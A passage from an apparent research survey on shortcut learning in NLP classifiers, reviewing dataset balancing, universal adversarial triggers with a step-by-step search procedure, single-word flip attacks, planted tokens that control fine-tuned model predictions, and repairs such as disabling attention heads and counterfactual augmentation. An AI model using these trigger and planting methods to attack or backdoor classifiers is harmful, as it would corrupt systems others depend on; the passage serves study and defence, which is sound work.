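Eisenstein points out that such a balance would be extremely rare. If writers negate only 10% of the time, "delicious" is positive in 90% of its occurrences, even when the data are collected without bias. He concludes that correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a cue to be spurious, and that only knowledge of the task can show which correlations are likely to fail. With a different group of reviewers, "pizza" may well stop predicting a positive label, but "amazing" is unlikely to.

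Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead but object to the suggested remedy of balancing every word across the labels. In their example training set of four texts, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still get every text right by memorising the pairs, and it will then be misled by the "very good" in "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean including each pair with both labels, which would leave nothing to learn.

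Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing these correlations is desirable. Readers often have to rely on a word's usual meaning when the context is ambiguous, and a model trained on balanced data could not learn to do so. But a model may rely on the usual meaning with too much confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. The classifier labeled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Three gradient-based saliency methods each placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words.

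*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), a follow-up, takes a position between the two sides. It distinguishes features that have no bearing on the label from features that affect the label but don't fully determine it, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. The word "great" and the numeric rating in a film review are both examples of the second kind.

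Much of the disagreement comes from different purposes. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a machine understands language, and they accept that relying on the word "amazing" is useful for someone who just wants accurate labels. Eisenstein's distinction is more helpful for explaining adversarial edits. If an attack succeeds with words that have a high PMI or z, the classifier probably learned its response to them from the data, but someone still has to judge whether the words bear on the label.

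### Triggers that work on any text

When an attack replaces a word, the prediction may change because of the word it removed. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, avoid this ambiguity by adding words and removing none. They search for a short sequence, called a universal trigger, that produces a chosen wrong label when they put it in front of almost any text. The search works as follows:

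1. Put a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts that have the same correct label.
2. Calculate the loss for the wrong label, and average its gradient at each filler position over the batch.
3. Use HotFlip's linear estimate to find the words in the vocabulary that should lower this loss most, try them, and keep the best.
4. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

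The same trigger has to work on many texts, so it reveals a general tendency of the classifier rather than a quirk of one sentence.

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers that would mislead an LSTM trained on SST-2, and excluded sentiment words so that the search would not simply return "amazing". The negative trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%. The positive trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%. None of these words shows whether a review is favourable, so the classifier responded to them for some other reason. "Comedy" could be a superficial correlate like the genre words discussed earlier. "Blutarsky" is a surname that few reviews are likely to contain, and its rarity could explain its effect equally well. Wallace and colleagues give no association scores for these triggers.

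In SNLI, most of the words that adversarial triggers exploit are strongly associated with a label. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut accuracy on pairs where the first sentence implies the second from about 90% to 0.5% or less for all three models tested. One model labelled 99.4% of these pairs as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI by their pointwise mutual information with each label, after adding 100 to the counts. All ten of the triggers they list for contradiction were in the top 3% for that label, including "nobody", "cats" and "aliens". Eight of the ten triggers for neutral were in the top 2%. For the implied label, only five of the ten were in the top 5%, and "conspicuous" ranked below most of the vocabulary.

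The attacks were also least effective where the trigger words least matched the label's superficial correlates. Triggers rarely made the models classify neutral or contradictory pairs as implication. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models judge implication mainly by how many words the two sentences share, which a fixed trigger can't increase.

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing words by PMI alone, without a search. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked", which all have high PMI with contradiction, in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1.5% and 3.8%. This is stronger evidence than the ranking because it shows that a high correlation in the data is enough to predict which words will fool the model. Some of the changed predictions may not be errors, though, since "no" can change what a sentence means, and a person might relabel the edited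 pair too. Adding "tv" is much less likely to change the correct label.

Wallace and colleagues found the SNLI triggers using two models with fixed word embeddings, but the triggers also lowered the accuracy of a third model, whose embeddings depend on context. On pairs where the first sentence implies the second, the third model lost slightly more accuracy than the other two. All three were trained on SNLI, so the dataset is a likely common cause of their vulnerability.

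Correlation explains much less in reading comprehension, where a model picks out the answer to a question from a passage. Wallace and colleagues put an answer of their choice, surrounded by trigger words, in front of each passage. For "why" questions, the trigger contained "because", the most predictive word before a real answer, but also "how", which never occurred near one. This trigger made one model give the planted answer to 31.6% of the "why" questions, while the best of 20 triggers assembled from high-PMI words never succeeded. For "who" questions, the trigger succeeded 48.3% of the time, compared with 25.5% for high-PMI words and 13.8% for the planted answer by itself. The model's response evidently depended on more than which words usually stand next to an answer.

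### Single words that flip many texts

Some ordinary adversarial edits also work by inserting the same few words again and again. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, noticed that "online" repeatedly made a classifier mistake business news for technology news. They define a word's flip capability, κ, as follows:

κ(w) = share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces some word in the text

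The attacker may choose the position, so measuring κ exactly meant trying every word of the vocabulary in every position. This took 197 hours on one graphics processor for AG News and 115 for a set of film reviews. On average, a word could flip 9% of the news items and 16% of the film reviews that BERT had classified correctly. 95% of the vocabulary could flip at least 6.5% of the news items and 12.4% of the reviews, and the top 0.1% of words could flip as many as 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews.

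The figures for ordinary words don't necessarily show that the words themselves mislead the classifier, because the new sentence didn't have to make sense or keep its meaning. If a review depends on the word "dull", replacing it with almost any other word may change the label, and perhaps should. Most of an average word's power to change labels could therefore come from removing genuine cues. The gap between average words and the top 0.1% is better evidence about the inserted words, because all of them could replace the same originals.

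Xu and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this gap. It takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ, tries them in different positions, and keeps the result that is most fluent and closest to the original. By changing a single word, it succeeded on 82.7% of AG News items and 93.5% of film reviews. People judged that 87% of the edited news items and 93% of the edited reviews kept their original label, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler. Most of the changed predictions are therefore real errors by the classifier.

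The same 50 words can flip so many different texts, which suggests that each word pushes the prediction in much the same direction wherever it appears. A word that correlates with a label would do this, and "online" is presumably more common in technology news than in business news. But a rare word with a poorly trained embedding might also have a large and consistent effect. Comparing the z-statistics and PMIs of the 50 words with those of equally frequent words with a low κ would help distinguish the two explanations.

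The defence used by Xu and colleagues is another hint, because part of its additional training inserts words that are at least 2.7 times as common under some other label, while keeping the text's correct label. Other parts insert random words or words chosen by gradient. The combined training cut the attack's success against BERT on AG News to 33.7%, while random words alone cut it to 66.2%. On film reviews the figures were 61.8% and 84.2%. Training the classifier not to rely on label-associated words may have contributed, but the gradient-chosen words made up half of each batch and could account for most of the gain.

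### Separating genuine words from spurious ones

Association scores and flip rates produce long lists that mix genuine cues with superficial ones. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) try to sort such lists automatically in three steps.

The first step finds the words that matter to a BERT classifier. It takes the attention weight that each word receives when the model forms its final summary of the text, multiplies it by the model's confidence, and averages the results over all the texts. It then takes the logarithm and subtracts a penalty for rarity:

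adjusted importance = log(importance) − λ / log(1 + number of occurrences)

With λ = 8, the penalty is 5.8 for a word that occurs three times and 1.2 for a word that occurs 1,000 times. Without it, words that occur only a few times could rank at the top by chance.

In the second step, Wang and colleagues run the same classifier on film reviews and restaurant reviews, rescale the importance scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract one dataset's scores from the other's. "Great" should matter in both, so its difference should be small. "Spielberg" should matter only for films, so the method flags it as a possible shortcut. But it also flags "delicious", which is a genuine cue that rarely appears in film reviews.

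The third step is meant to remove genuine cues like "delicious" from the list of suspected spurious words. It replaces each word on the list with synonyms and measures how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Synonyms of a genuine cue should support the same label, but a near-synonym of a spurious word may not have the same accidental correlation. In one product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned a negative prediction into a positive one, so "bread" stayed on the list.

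To check the results, Wang and colleagues showed three people each word in several sentences and asked whether it determined the sentiment. A word counted as a true shortcut if the answer was no. The table gives the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step.

| Dataset (Wang and colleagues) | Important words | After comparing datasets | After trying synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
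| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The sorting clearly helps, but people considered two thirds of the words on the final SST-2 list genuine. The perfect score for kitchen products is less impressive because 78% of the important words were already shortcuts before sorting. Many of these shortcuts were brands and products, such as "Cuisinart" and "utensils".

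The synonym step can wrongly reject genuine cues, because accuracy may fall only because the substitute is rare or fits badly. The comparison step misses any superficial correlate that the two datasets share.

The first step is also open to doubt, since attention was a poor guide to the important words in Tuck and Verma's detector. When Wang and colleagues used integrated gradients instead, the share of true shortcuts in the top 50 hardly changed, at 34% for SST-2 and 60% for Yelp. This doesn't show that either method is faithful, because the people who judged the words saw the sentences but not how the model used them. If a word that the classifier ignores reached the list by mistake, it would still count as a shortcut. The list is also somewhat unstable, since only 56% of the top 50 words stay the same when λ changes from 4 to 10.

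Wang and colleagues' formula may have missed many cues for negative sentiment. They give words a negative score when the classifier predicts "negative", and a negative number has no logarithm. The most important words they list for SST-2, such as "terrific" and "heartfelt", are all favourable.

Stronger evidence comes from a test in which some of the shortcuts were known in advance. Wang and colleagues used biographies of surgeons and other physicians from which earlier researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons, so that gender predicted occupation. Six of the ten highest-ranked words were gendered, such as "she" and "mrs.", and the top 50 included nine of the 12 gendered words the earlier researchers had listed. These words correlated with the label much more strongly than most words in ordinary reviews do, which probably made them easier to find.

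The review experiments give little evidence that the classifiers relied much on the listed words. Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed shortcuts, retrained the models, and tested them on reviews of other kinds of product or of films. In six such tests, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +1.4 percentage points. Either the original models had not relied heavily on these words, or the retrained models used other words in their place.

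### Planting one token during fine-tuning

With a planted cue, researchers know the correlation exactly and can vary it. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, did this with language models of up to 24 billion parameters, far larger than the BERT models in the planted-shortcut tests described earlier. They trained most of them with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to adapt a large model to a new task. LoRA leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

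new weights = W + BA

If W is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, then B has 1,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 1,000 columns. The rank r limits how complex the correction can be. Training adjusts 2,000 numbers at rank 1 and 128,000 at rank 64, instead of the full million.

Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts with one label. In the clearest test, they added one date to every training review with that label and trained the models at rank 64. They then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, regardless of label. The table shows how the models classified these reviews.

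| Model (Mateos Salles and colleagues) | Classified as label 0 | Classified as label 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No planted date | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date planted in label 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date planted in label 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

One token, a date, decided at least 98% of the predictions. A date has no bearing on whether a review is favourable, so the exploited word here is certainly a superficial correlate. It was also nearly perfectly correlated with the label, unlike most real words, such as those Ravuru and Srivastava removed from film reviews with hardly any effect.

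The researchers also varied the share of the label's training texts that contained the token, which changes z but hardly changes PMI. If all of IMDb's 12,500 positive training reviews contain the token and no negative review does, its PMI is 1 bit and its z is √12,500 ≈ 112. If only a quarter of the positive reviews contain it, its PMI is still 1 bit, but z falls to 56. The token's absence also becomes less informative. A review without the token must be negative in the first case but has a 43% chance of being positive in the second, so the model has to use the rest of the text to classify it.

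To compare these settings, Mateos Salles and colleagues measured the difference in each model's accuracy between ordinary texts and texts in which the token accompanied its label as often as in training. For a model with 22 million parameters, trained with one token per altered text, the difference grew with rank, and it grew most when at least half of the label's training texts contained the token.

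The table shows the difference, in percentage points, for a model with 335 million parameters on IMDb. Half of the training reviews with the chosen label contained the planted material.

| Planted material (Mateos Salles and colleagues) | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One date | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| One country name | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| One HTML tag | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
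| Dates, 10% of the text's length | 11.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Country names, 10% | 8.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| HTML tags, 10% | 9.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

With one token per text, a higher rank increased the difference for country names and HTML tags but slightly reduced it for dates. With many tokens per text, a higher rank always reduced the difference. Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a higher rank makes a model more vulnerable when each text contains few such tokens but more robust when it contains many.

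The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from these figures, because the token can only improve accuracy on texts that the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose that half of the positive test reviews contain the token and that two models always predict "positive" when it appears. If the first model would otherwise miss 20% of positive reviews, the token corrects half of those errors, which raises accuracy on positive reviews by 10 points and average accuracy over the two labels by 5. If the second model would otherwise miss only 4%, the average rises by 1 point. Both models rely completely on the token, but the more accurate one shows a much smaller difference. Higher ranks may have reduced the difference just by making the models better at the task.

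The same problem affects comparisons between models. With the heavier planting at rank 1, the difference was 20.1 points for the 22-million-parameter model and 1.0 for Llama-3-8B, but the larger model may have had fewer errors for the token to correct. Adding the token to texts with the wrong label, as in the test with 25,000 reviews, would be fairer.

The problem also occurs without LoRA. When Mateos Salles and colleagues trained five models on IMDb by adjusting all the weights, the difference ranged from 1.5 to 14.8 points. It was largest for OpenELM-3B, which showed a difference of at most 8.6 points with LoRA.

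## Does removing a suspected cue remove the failure?

Removing a suspected cue tests whether it causes a classifier's errors. If it does, the errors should become rarer without it, while accuracy on texts that never contained the cue should stay about the same. This is a stronger test than saliency highlighting, which shows only that a word influences the classifier, or word counts, which show only that the word correlates with a label.

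Editing a suspected cue in the input shows whether a trained classifier's predictions depend on it. Removing the cue from the training data shows what a new classifier learns without it, which may be a different shortcut. Disabling part of the model shows which calculations connect the cue to the label.

### Switching off the heads that respond to a name

In the experiment with planted actors' names, Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how GPT-2 turned a name into a label, then tried to block that process. They had converted IMDb reviews into templates in which they could replace an actor's name with another of the same gender. They arbitrarily chose a "good" actor to plant in positive training reviews and a "bad" actor to plant in negative ones. They then tested GPT-2 on three versions of about 10,000 reviews, with the original name, the good actor's name and the bad actor's name. Only the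 name differed between versions, so any change in the prediction was due to the name.

When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier was right about 84.1% of positive reviews with their original names but only 54.3% with the bad actor. For negative reviews, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the good actor. The average loss from a misleading name was therefore

½ [(84.1 − 54.3) + (69.9 − 33.4)] ≈ 33 percentage points

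When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the good actor's name cut accuracy on negative reviews to between 1% and 7% in all four training runs. At 0.1%, the same name lowered accuracy by about 15 points in two runs and by less than one point in the other two.

To find the parts of the model responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching. GPT-2's attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and its other main components, called MLP layers, transform the information at each position separately. The method has three steps:

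1. Run the classifier on a positive review with the bad actor and record the difference between the two label logits.
2. Run it on the same review with a neutral name of the same length, and save the output of every component.
3. Run the first version again with one component's output replaced by the saved one. If the logit difference changes a lot, that component carries some of the name's effect.

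A few attention heads in the last layers had by far the largest direct effect. They depended mainly on MLP layers, especially the first, which appear to add information about the actor at the name's position. The heads then copy this information to the end of the text, where the model produces its label. Each token in GPT-2 has access only to earlier tokens, so the information at the name's position can't reflect anything the reviewer wrote later, and in that sense the label is determined early in the text.

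This route accounts for only part of the effect. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% with neutral names to 63.5% with the bad actor's name. When the researchers kept the neutral name but copied in the bad actor's signal along this route alone, accuracy was 72.1%, so the route reproduced a little over half of the loss.

Eshuijs and colleagues built their saliency method, head-based token attribution, on these findings. It selects the heads that shift the label logits most and scores each token i by

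score(i) = Σ over heads (attention to token i) × (logit shift from copying token i)

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a name and 5% to "dozed", and copying the information at either position would shift the logits by 2 towards "negative". The method multiplies the attention by the shift, so the name scores 1.2 and "dozed" scores 0.1. In a review that ended with "4/10", the method gave its highest score to the "10", because the rating is incomplete until that token, while LIME's top token was "vampire". The method is weaker when a classifier uses the whole sentence rather than a shortcut, because information about the sentence may collect at the final full stop, which would then get a high score that doesn't show which words mattered.

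The intervention itself was to switch the selected heads off. The table shows the classifier's accuracy before and after.

| Test reviews (Eshuijs and colleagues) | Heads on | Heads off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive, original name | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive, bad actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Positive, good actor | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Negative, original name | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative, good actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |
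| Negative, bad actor | 88.7% | 74.8% |

The average loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original names hardly changed. One would expect this if the heads carried the shortcut and little else that the classifier needed. Most of the benefit from a helpful name also disappeared, as the third and last rows show. But the figures match only one of the four models trained at this frequency, and Eshuijs and colleagues planted no other kind of cue. They also warn that later heads can compensate for disabled ones, so disabling a head may not remove the shortcut even when the head matters.

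### Averaging over edited copies

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model as it is and edit its input. Their method works like this:

1. The user names the cue and lists its possible values, such as "man" and "woman" for the subject of a biography.
2. A program or a second language model makes one copy of the text for each value, changing nothing else.
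3. The classifier gives a probability for each copy.
4. The method takes a weighted average of these probabilities.

If M is the classifier's probability and wₛ is the weight for value s, the result is

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ · M(copy of x with value s)

If the editing is perfect, two biographies that differ only in gender produce the same copies, so with fixed weights they get the same result.

Averaging the predictions for the male and female copies of a text with equal weights removes the cue but distorts the classifier's confidence. Suppose that 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men, 95% of the paralegals are women, and the two occupations are equally common. If the rest of a biography makes "paralegal" 73% likely, a classifier that has learned these proportions will assign "paralegal" a probability of 98% for the female copy and 13% for the male one. The average, 55%, still favors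 "paralegal" but is too low. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, averaging with any fixed weights still ranks texts as well as the best predictor that ignores the cue.

To correct the confidence, the weights should reflect how often each value accompanied similar content in training. In the example, about 71% of such biographies would be about women, and 0.71 × 98% + 0.29 × 13% gives back the 73%. Users rarely have the training data, so Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from how probable the language model finds each copy's wording. This can fail if the model has learned the labels but not the texts, or if one kind of edit reads more naturally than the other. Their recommended version therefore makes three checks on unlabelled texts:

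- Changing the cue must shift the predictions noticeably.
- The weights must not pile up on one value.
- The weights must vary with the rest of the text in the expected direction.

If any check fails, it uses equal weights.

They tested this on two tasks, using six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In the first, a model judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. Each text ended with an opinion that the solution was correct, that it was incorrect, or that the writer was unsure. In the training data, 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones came with the opinion "incorrect". In the second task, a model distinguished attorneys' biographies from paralegals', with gender as the cue in the proportions above.

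The table shows the AUROC for telling the two labels apart, where guessing scores 50%. The "matched" test sets keep the link between cue and label found in training, the "balanced" ones remove it, and the "reversed" ones reverse it. The last column is for models trained on data in which the cue was unrelated to the label.

| Task and test set (Matton and colleagues) | Unedited text | Edited copies | Balanced training |
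| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, reversed | 6.2% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Mathematics, balanced | 56.3% | 72.5% | 70.3% |
| Mathematics, matched | 96.1% | 72.5% | 70.7% |
| Occupation, reversed | 27.1% | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Occupation, balanced | 74.7% | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| Occupation, matched | 98.8% | 92.1% | 95.8% |

Removing the opinion lowered accuracy on the matched mathematics test by 24 points. The drop shows how little of the original 96% came from checking the mathematics. It doesn't count against the method, because the opinion did predict the label on that test.

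These models had learned to predict the whole text as well as the label. When models were trained to predict only the label, editing the cue out of the input raised the AUROC on the reversed mathematics test from 7.7% to 67.6%, while balanced training reached 79.1%. Removing the cue stops the model from using it, but doesn't teach the model what it might have learned from better data.

The opinion also misled models that had no extra training. Their AUROC on the reversed test was 11.3%, and editing raised it to 60.9%. For occupation, editing raised AUROC only from 76.2% to 79.2%, so gender was a much weaker cue in these models until the researchers strengthened it.

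The method requires someone to already know the cue and be able to edit it cleanly. For the opinions, a program could swap one sentence for another. For the biographies, the researchers used one language model to change names and pronouns and another to check the edits. They tested a paralegal's biography only if the first model could produce male, female and neutral versions, so the results may overstate how well the method works on texts where the cue is harder to separate from the rest.

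### Rewriting the training data

Counterfactually edited examples remove a cue's correlation with the label without anyone having to name the cue. Kaushik and colleagues, for example, paid people to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 film reviews. A review of a horror film then appears in the training data twice, once as negative and once as positive, with the word "horror" in both. "Horror" and "romantic" had been among the strongest cues in a simple linear classifier, but they no longer predicted the label once the classifier was trained on both versions.

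The researchers compared classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions. The LSTM's accuracy on revised test reviews rose from 59.6% to 92.0%, and BERT's from 86.1% to 95.1%. These gains partly reflect familiarity with the revisions, since the same group of people had rewritten the training and test reviews, and BERT could distinguish revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. On reviews from other sources, which are a better test, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% for Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% for Yelp. Its accuracy on the original IMDb reviews fell by 1.7 points.

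Deleting the edited passages worked much less well. Kaushik and colleagues cut them from the original training reviews, trained classifiers on the remaining text, and tested them on complete reviews. The LSTM classified 60.2% of the test reviews correctly, so the remaining text still predicted the label slightly, although it was compatible with either sentiment. BERT classified only 49.2% correctly. The cuts removed most of the expressed opinion and left the training texts full of gaps, quite unlike the test reviews, so BERT's score doesn't show that it had relied only on the deleted words.

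Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024), in *RAZOR*, replace the human editors with a language model and keep the labels the same. Their main dataset is FEVER, in which a classifier judges whether a passage from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. Claims containing "not" are usually false there, so a classifier may learn to reject them without reading the evidence. RAZOR looks for texts whose words and word positions are unusual for the other label:

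shortcut score = 1 − average similarity to texts with the other label

The similarity depends on how distinctive each word is and where it occurs, not on its meaning. GPT-3.5 writes several new versions of each high-scoring text, and a second query checks that the label still applies. The version with the lowest shortcut score replaces the original, and the process repeats. In a sample of 500 pairs, the rewriting cut the number of negations by more than a third, although the program had no instruction to look for them.

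### Mixing typical and atypical examples

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, keep the training texts but change how the model learns from them. They first train a very small model, which picks up little beyond the simplest patterns. The training texts it gets wrong are probably ones where the shortcuts fail. When the main model then trains on a text that the small model got right, the method mixes in a random text that it got wrong, with the same label:

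mixed representation = (1 − λ) × typical text + λ × atypical text

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the typical text always contributes at least half of the blend. For example, if most harmless comments in a toxicity dataset mention men, the method will sometimes blend one of those comments with a harmless comment that mentions women. The label stays the same, but its link to the word "male" weakens.

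The next table compares the three approaches on ordinary test sets and on shifted ones, where the usual shortcuts are less useful. MNLI is an inference dataset drawn from several kinds of writing. HANS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words and is designed to expose classifiers that rely on word overlap. All the classifiers are BERT models.

| Method and training data | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
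| --- | --- | --- |
| Human edits, IMDb (Kaushik and colleagues) | 90.2% → 88.5% | Yelp: 85.3% → 89.4% |
| RAZOR, FEVER (Yang and colleagues) | 87.9% → 88.7% | FEVER-Adversarial: 64.1% → 66.7% |
| RAZOR, SNLI (Yang and colleagues) | 91.7% → 93.2% | MNLI: 70.2% → 74.1% |
| Mixing, FEVER (Korakakis and colleagues) | 88.4% → 87.8% | Shifted FEVER: 55.9% → 68.7% |
| Mixing, MNLI (Korakakis and colleagues) | 84.9% → 84.6% | HANS: 62.4% → 75.6% |

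Mixing produced the largest gains and barely reduced performance on ordinary texts. It also helped classify the toxicity of online comments. In one large dataset, accuracy on the groups where the usual cues fail rose from 63.5% to 73.9%, while average accuracy fell from 85.2% to 84.7%.

RAZOR's results are harder to interpret and don't establish that negation, or any other particular word, caused the original errors. The improvement on FEVER-Adversarial is about as large as the reported spread of the results. Accuracy also rose on the ordinary tests, where the shortcuts still work and removing them shouldn't help, so GPT-3.5's rewriting may have improved the data in some other way, perhaps by making the wording more varied.

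A classifier can become more accurate on a shifted test and still represent the cue internally. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a second model could recover the shortcut from a classifier's internal representations. For word overlap, the score was 2.9 after ordinary training and 2.7 after mixing, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. With one competing method, accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 71.9%, but the score also rose, to 4.5. These classifiers evidently relied less on overlap but still represented it, in one case more clearly than before.

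### New cues in place of old ones

Counterfactual editing can fail because people tend to make the same few edits. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from SNLI. The first sentence describes a woman's two children eating a pizza, and the second says that the two children are eating something. An editor makes the second sentence contradict the first by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears once with each label, so a model trained on both versions learns to treat it as uninformative. But "two" is a genuine cue, because changing it to "three" would also have created a contradiction.

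Joshi and He analysed a simplified linear model in which the spurious cues are as strong as the genuine ones. If the edits cover less than about 77% of the genuine signal, training on edited examples leaves the model further from the ideal one than training without them.

RoBERTa showed the same problem when trained on 1,400 SNLI examples that were either all original or half edited with a single type of change. Compared with training on only original examples, training with edits that inserted words raised accuracy on new examples of that kind from 74.9% to 79.3%. It also lowered accuracy on examples with an edited negation from 69.3% to 55.0%, a drop that a test on insertions alone would have missed.

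Combining all the kinds of edit helped little more. Training with edited SNLI examples barely changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI (from 59.7% to 60.2%) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. The edited examples helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Joshi and He suggest that a more thoroughly pretrained model gains less because it already learns many of the genuine cues from ordinary examples.

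The edits also strengthened a known shortcut. People often created contradictions by adding "not" or "no", so negation predicted contradiction even better in the edited data than in the original. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation but weren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Redwood's violence filter may have picked up a similar shortcut when it was retrained on rewritten texts, by learning to recognise their stilted style.

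### Adversarial edits and natural shifts

Unlike adversarial edits, the rewritten film reviews reverse the correct label, so a good classifier should change its answer. Joshi and He point out that training on edits that preserve the label teaches a classifier not to overreact to small changes, while training on edits that reverse the label teaches it to respond to changes that matter. A classifier could therefore get much better at classifying rewritten reviews and still fail when someone changes "film" to "films".

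The results for actors' names, opinions and gender are relevant to adversarial edits because in each case the researchers changed a cue in individual texts without changing the correct label, then prevented most of the resulting errors. An attacker who inserted the bad actor's name into a favourable review would succeed much less often once the heads were switched off. However, each repair protects only against the cue that the researchers chose. Averaging over male and female versions of a biography does not protect against a misleading synonym, whereas the frequency-guided repair is at least meant to replace any rare word.

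Most of the gains from changing the training data are on natural shifts, such as the move from IMDb to Yelp. These include the gains on FEVER-Adversarial, which consists of claims without the usual shortcuts rather than texts with words replaced by an attack. The test closest to an attack in these studies adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each MNLI pair, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. Training on counterfactual edits lowered accuracy on this test from 57.5% to 49.6%. On MNLI stress tests from the same collection, mixing raised accuracy from 62.9% to 66.5%, a much smaller gain than its 13 points on HANS.

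None of these studies reports running TextFooler or a similar attack both before and after removing a cue. Such a test would have to let the attack search again after the removal, because replaying the old edits would show only that those edits had stopped working. The attack might find others that worked just as well.

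## How do these failures compare with shortcuts in other language tasks?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far read a single text, and the shortcut is usually a word in it. Other tasks require the model to relate two texts, for example to decide whether one sentence follows from another or to find the phrase in a passage that answers a question. A shortcut can then lie in one of the texts, in the overlap between them, or in something less definite, such as tone. The shortcuts also differ in how they entered the data, which test exposes them, and whether highlighted words could reveal them.

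### Answering from half of the input

In natural language inference, a model classifies whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second, the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or is neutral. A model that sees only the hypothesis should have no way to tell. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier using only the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% of the main MNLI test set correctly. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

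The cues came from the habits of crowd workers, who saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For entailment, they replaced specific words like "guitar" with general ones like "instrument". For neutral, they added a cause or a purpose. For contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions probably contributed, because their example of an entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the five strongest cues for entailment. Length was also a cue, as half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral.

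Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. A model that used the hypotheses exactly as the hypothesis-only classifier did would have scored zero on the second group, so the full model had learned something more, either from the premises or from subtler cues in the hypotheses.

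Replacing crowd workers with a language model doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT model trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4. GPT-4's writing apparently shows the same patterns as the crowd workers' writing, but more strongly, perhaps because it learned from similar text.

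The full task becomes much harder when data is collected adversarially, with people writing examples that fool a current model. In the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a RoBERTa model trained on the new data scored about 43%. A version given only the hypotheses scored about 42%, so the premises hardly helped.

A similar problem explained a surprisingly good result in argument comprehension. The model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements, called warrants, makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant says that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one says that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below people without training. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural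 Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, suspected that it was relying on words like "not", and defined two quantities for any such cue:

- coverage = share of examples in which exactly one of the two warrants contains the cue
- productivity = among those examples, the share in which the warrant with the cue is correct

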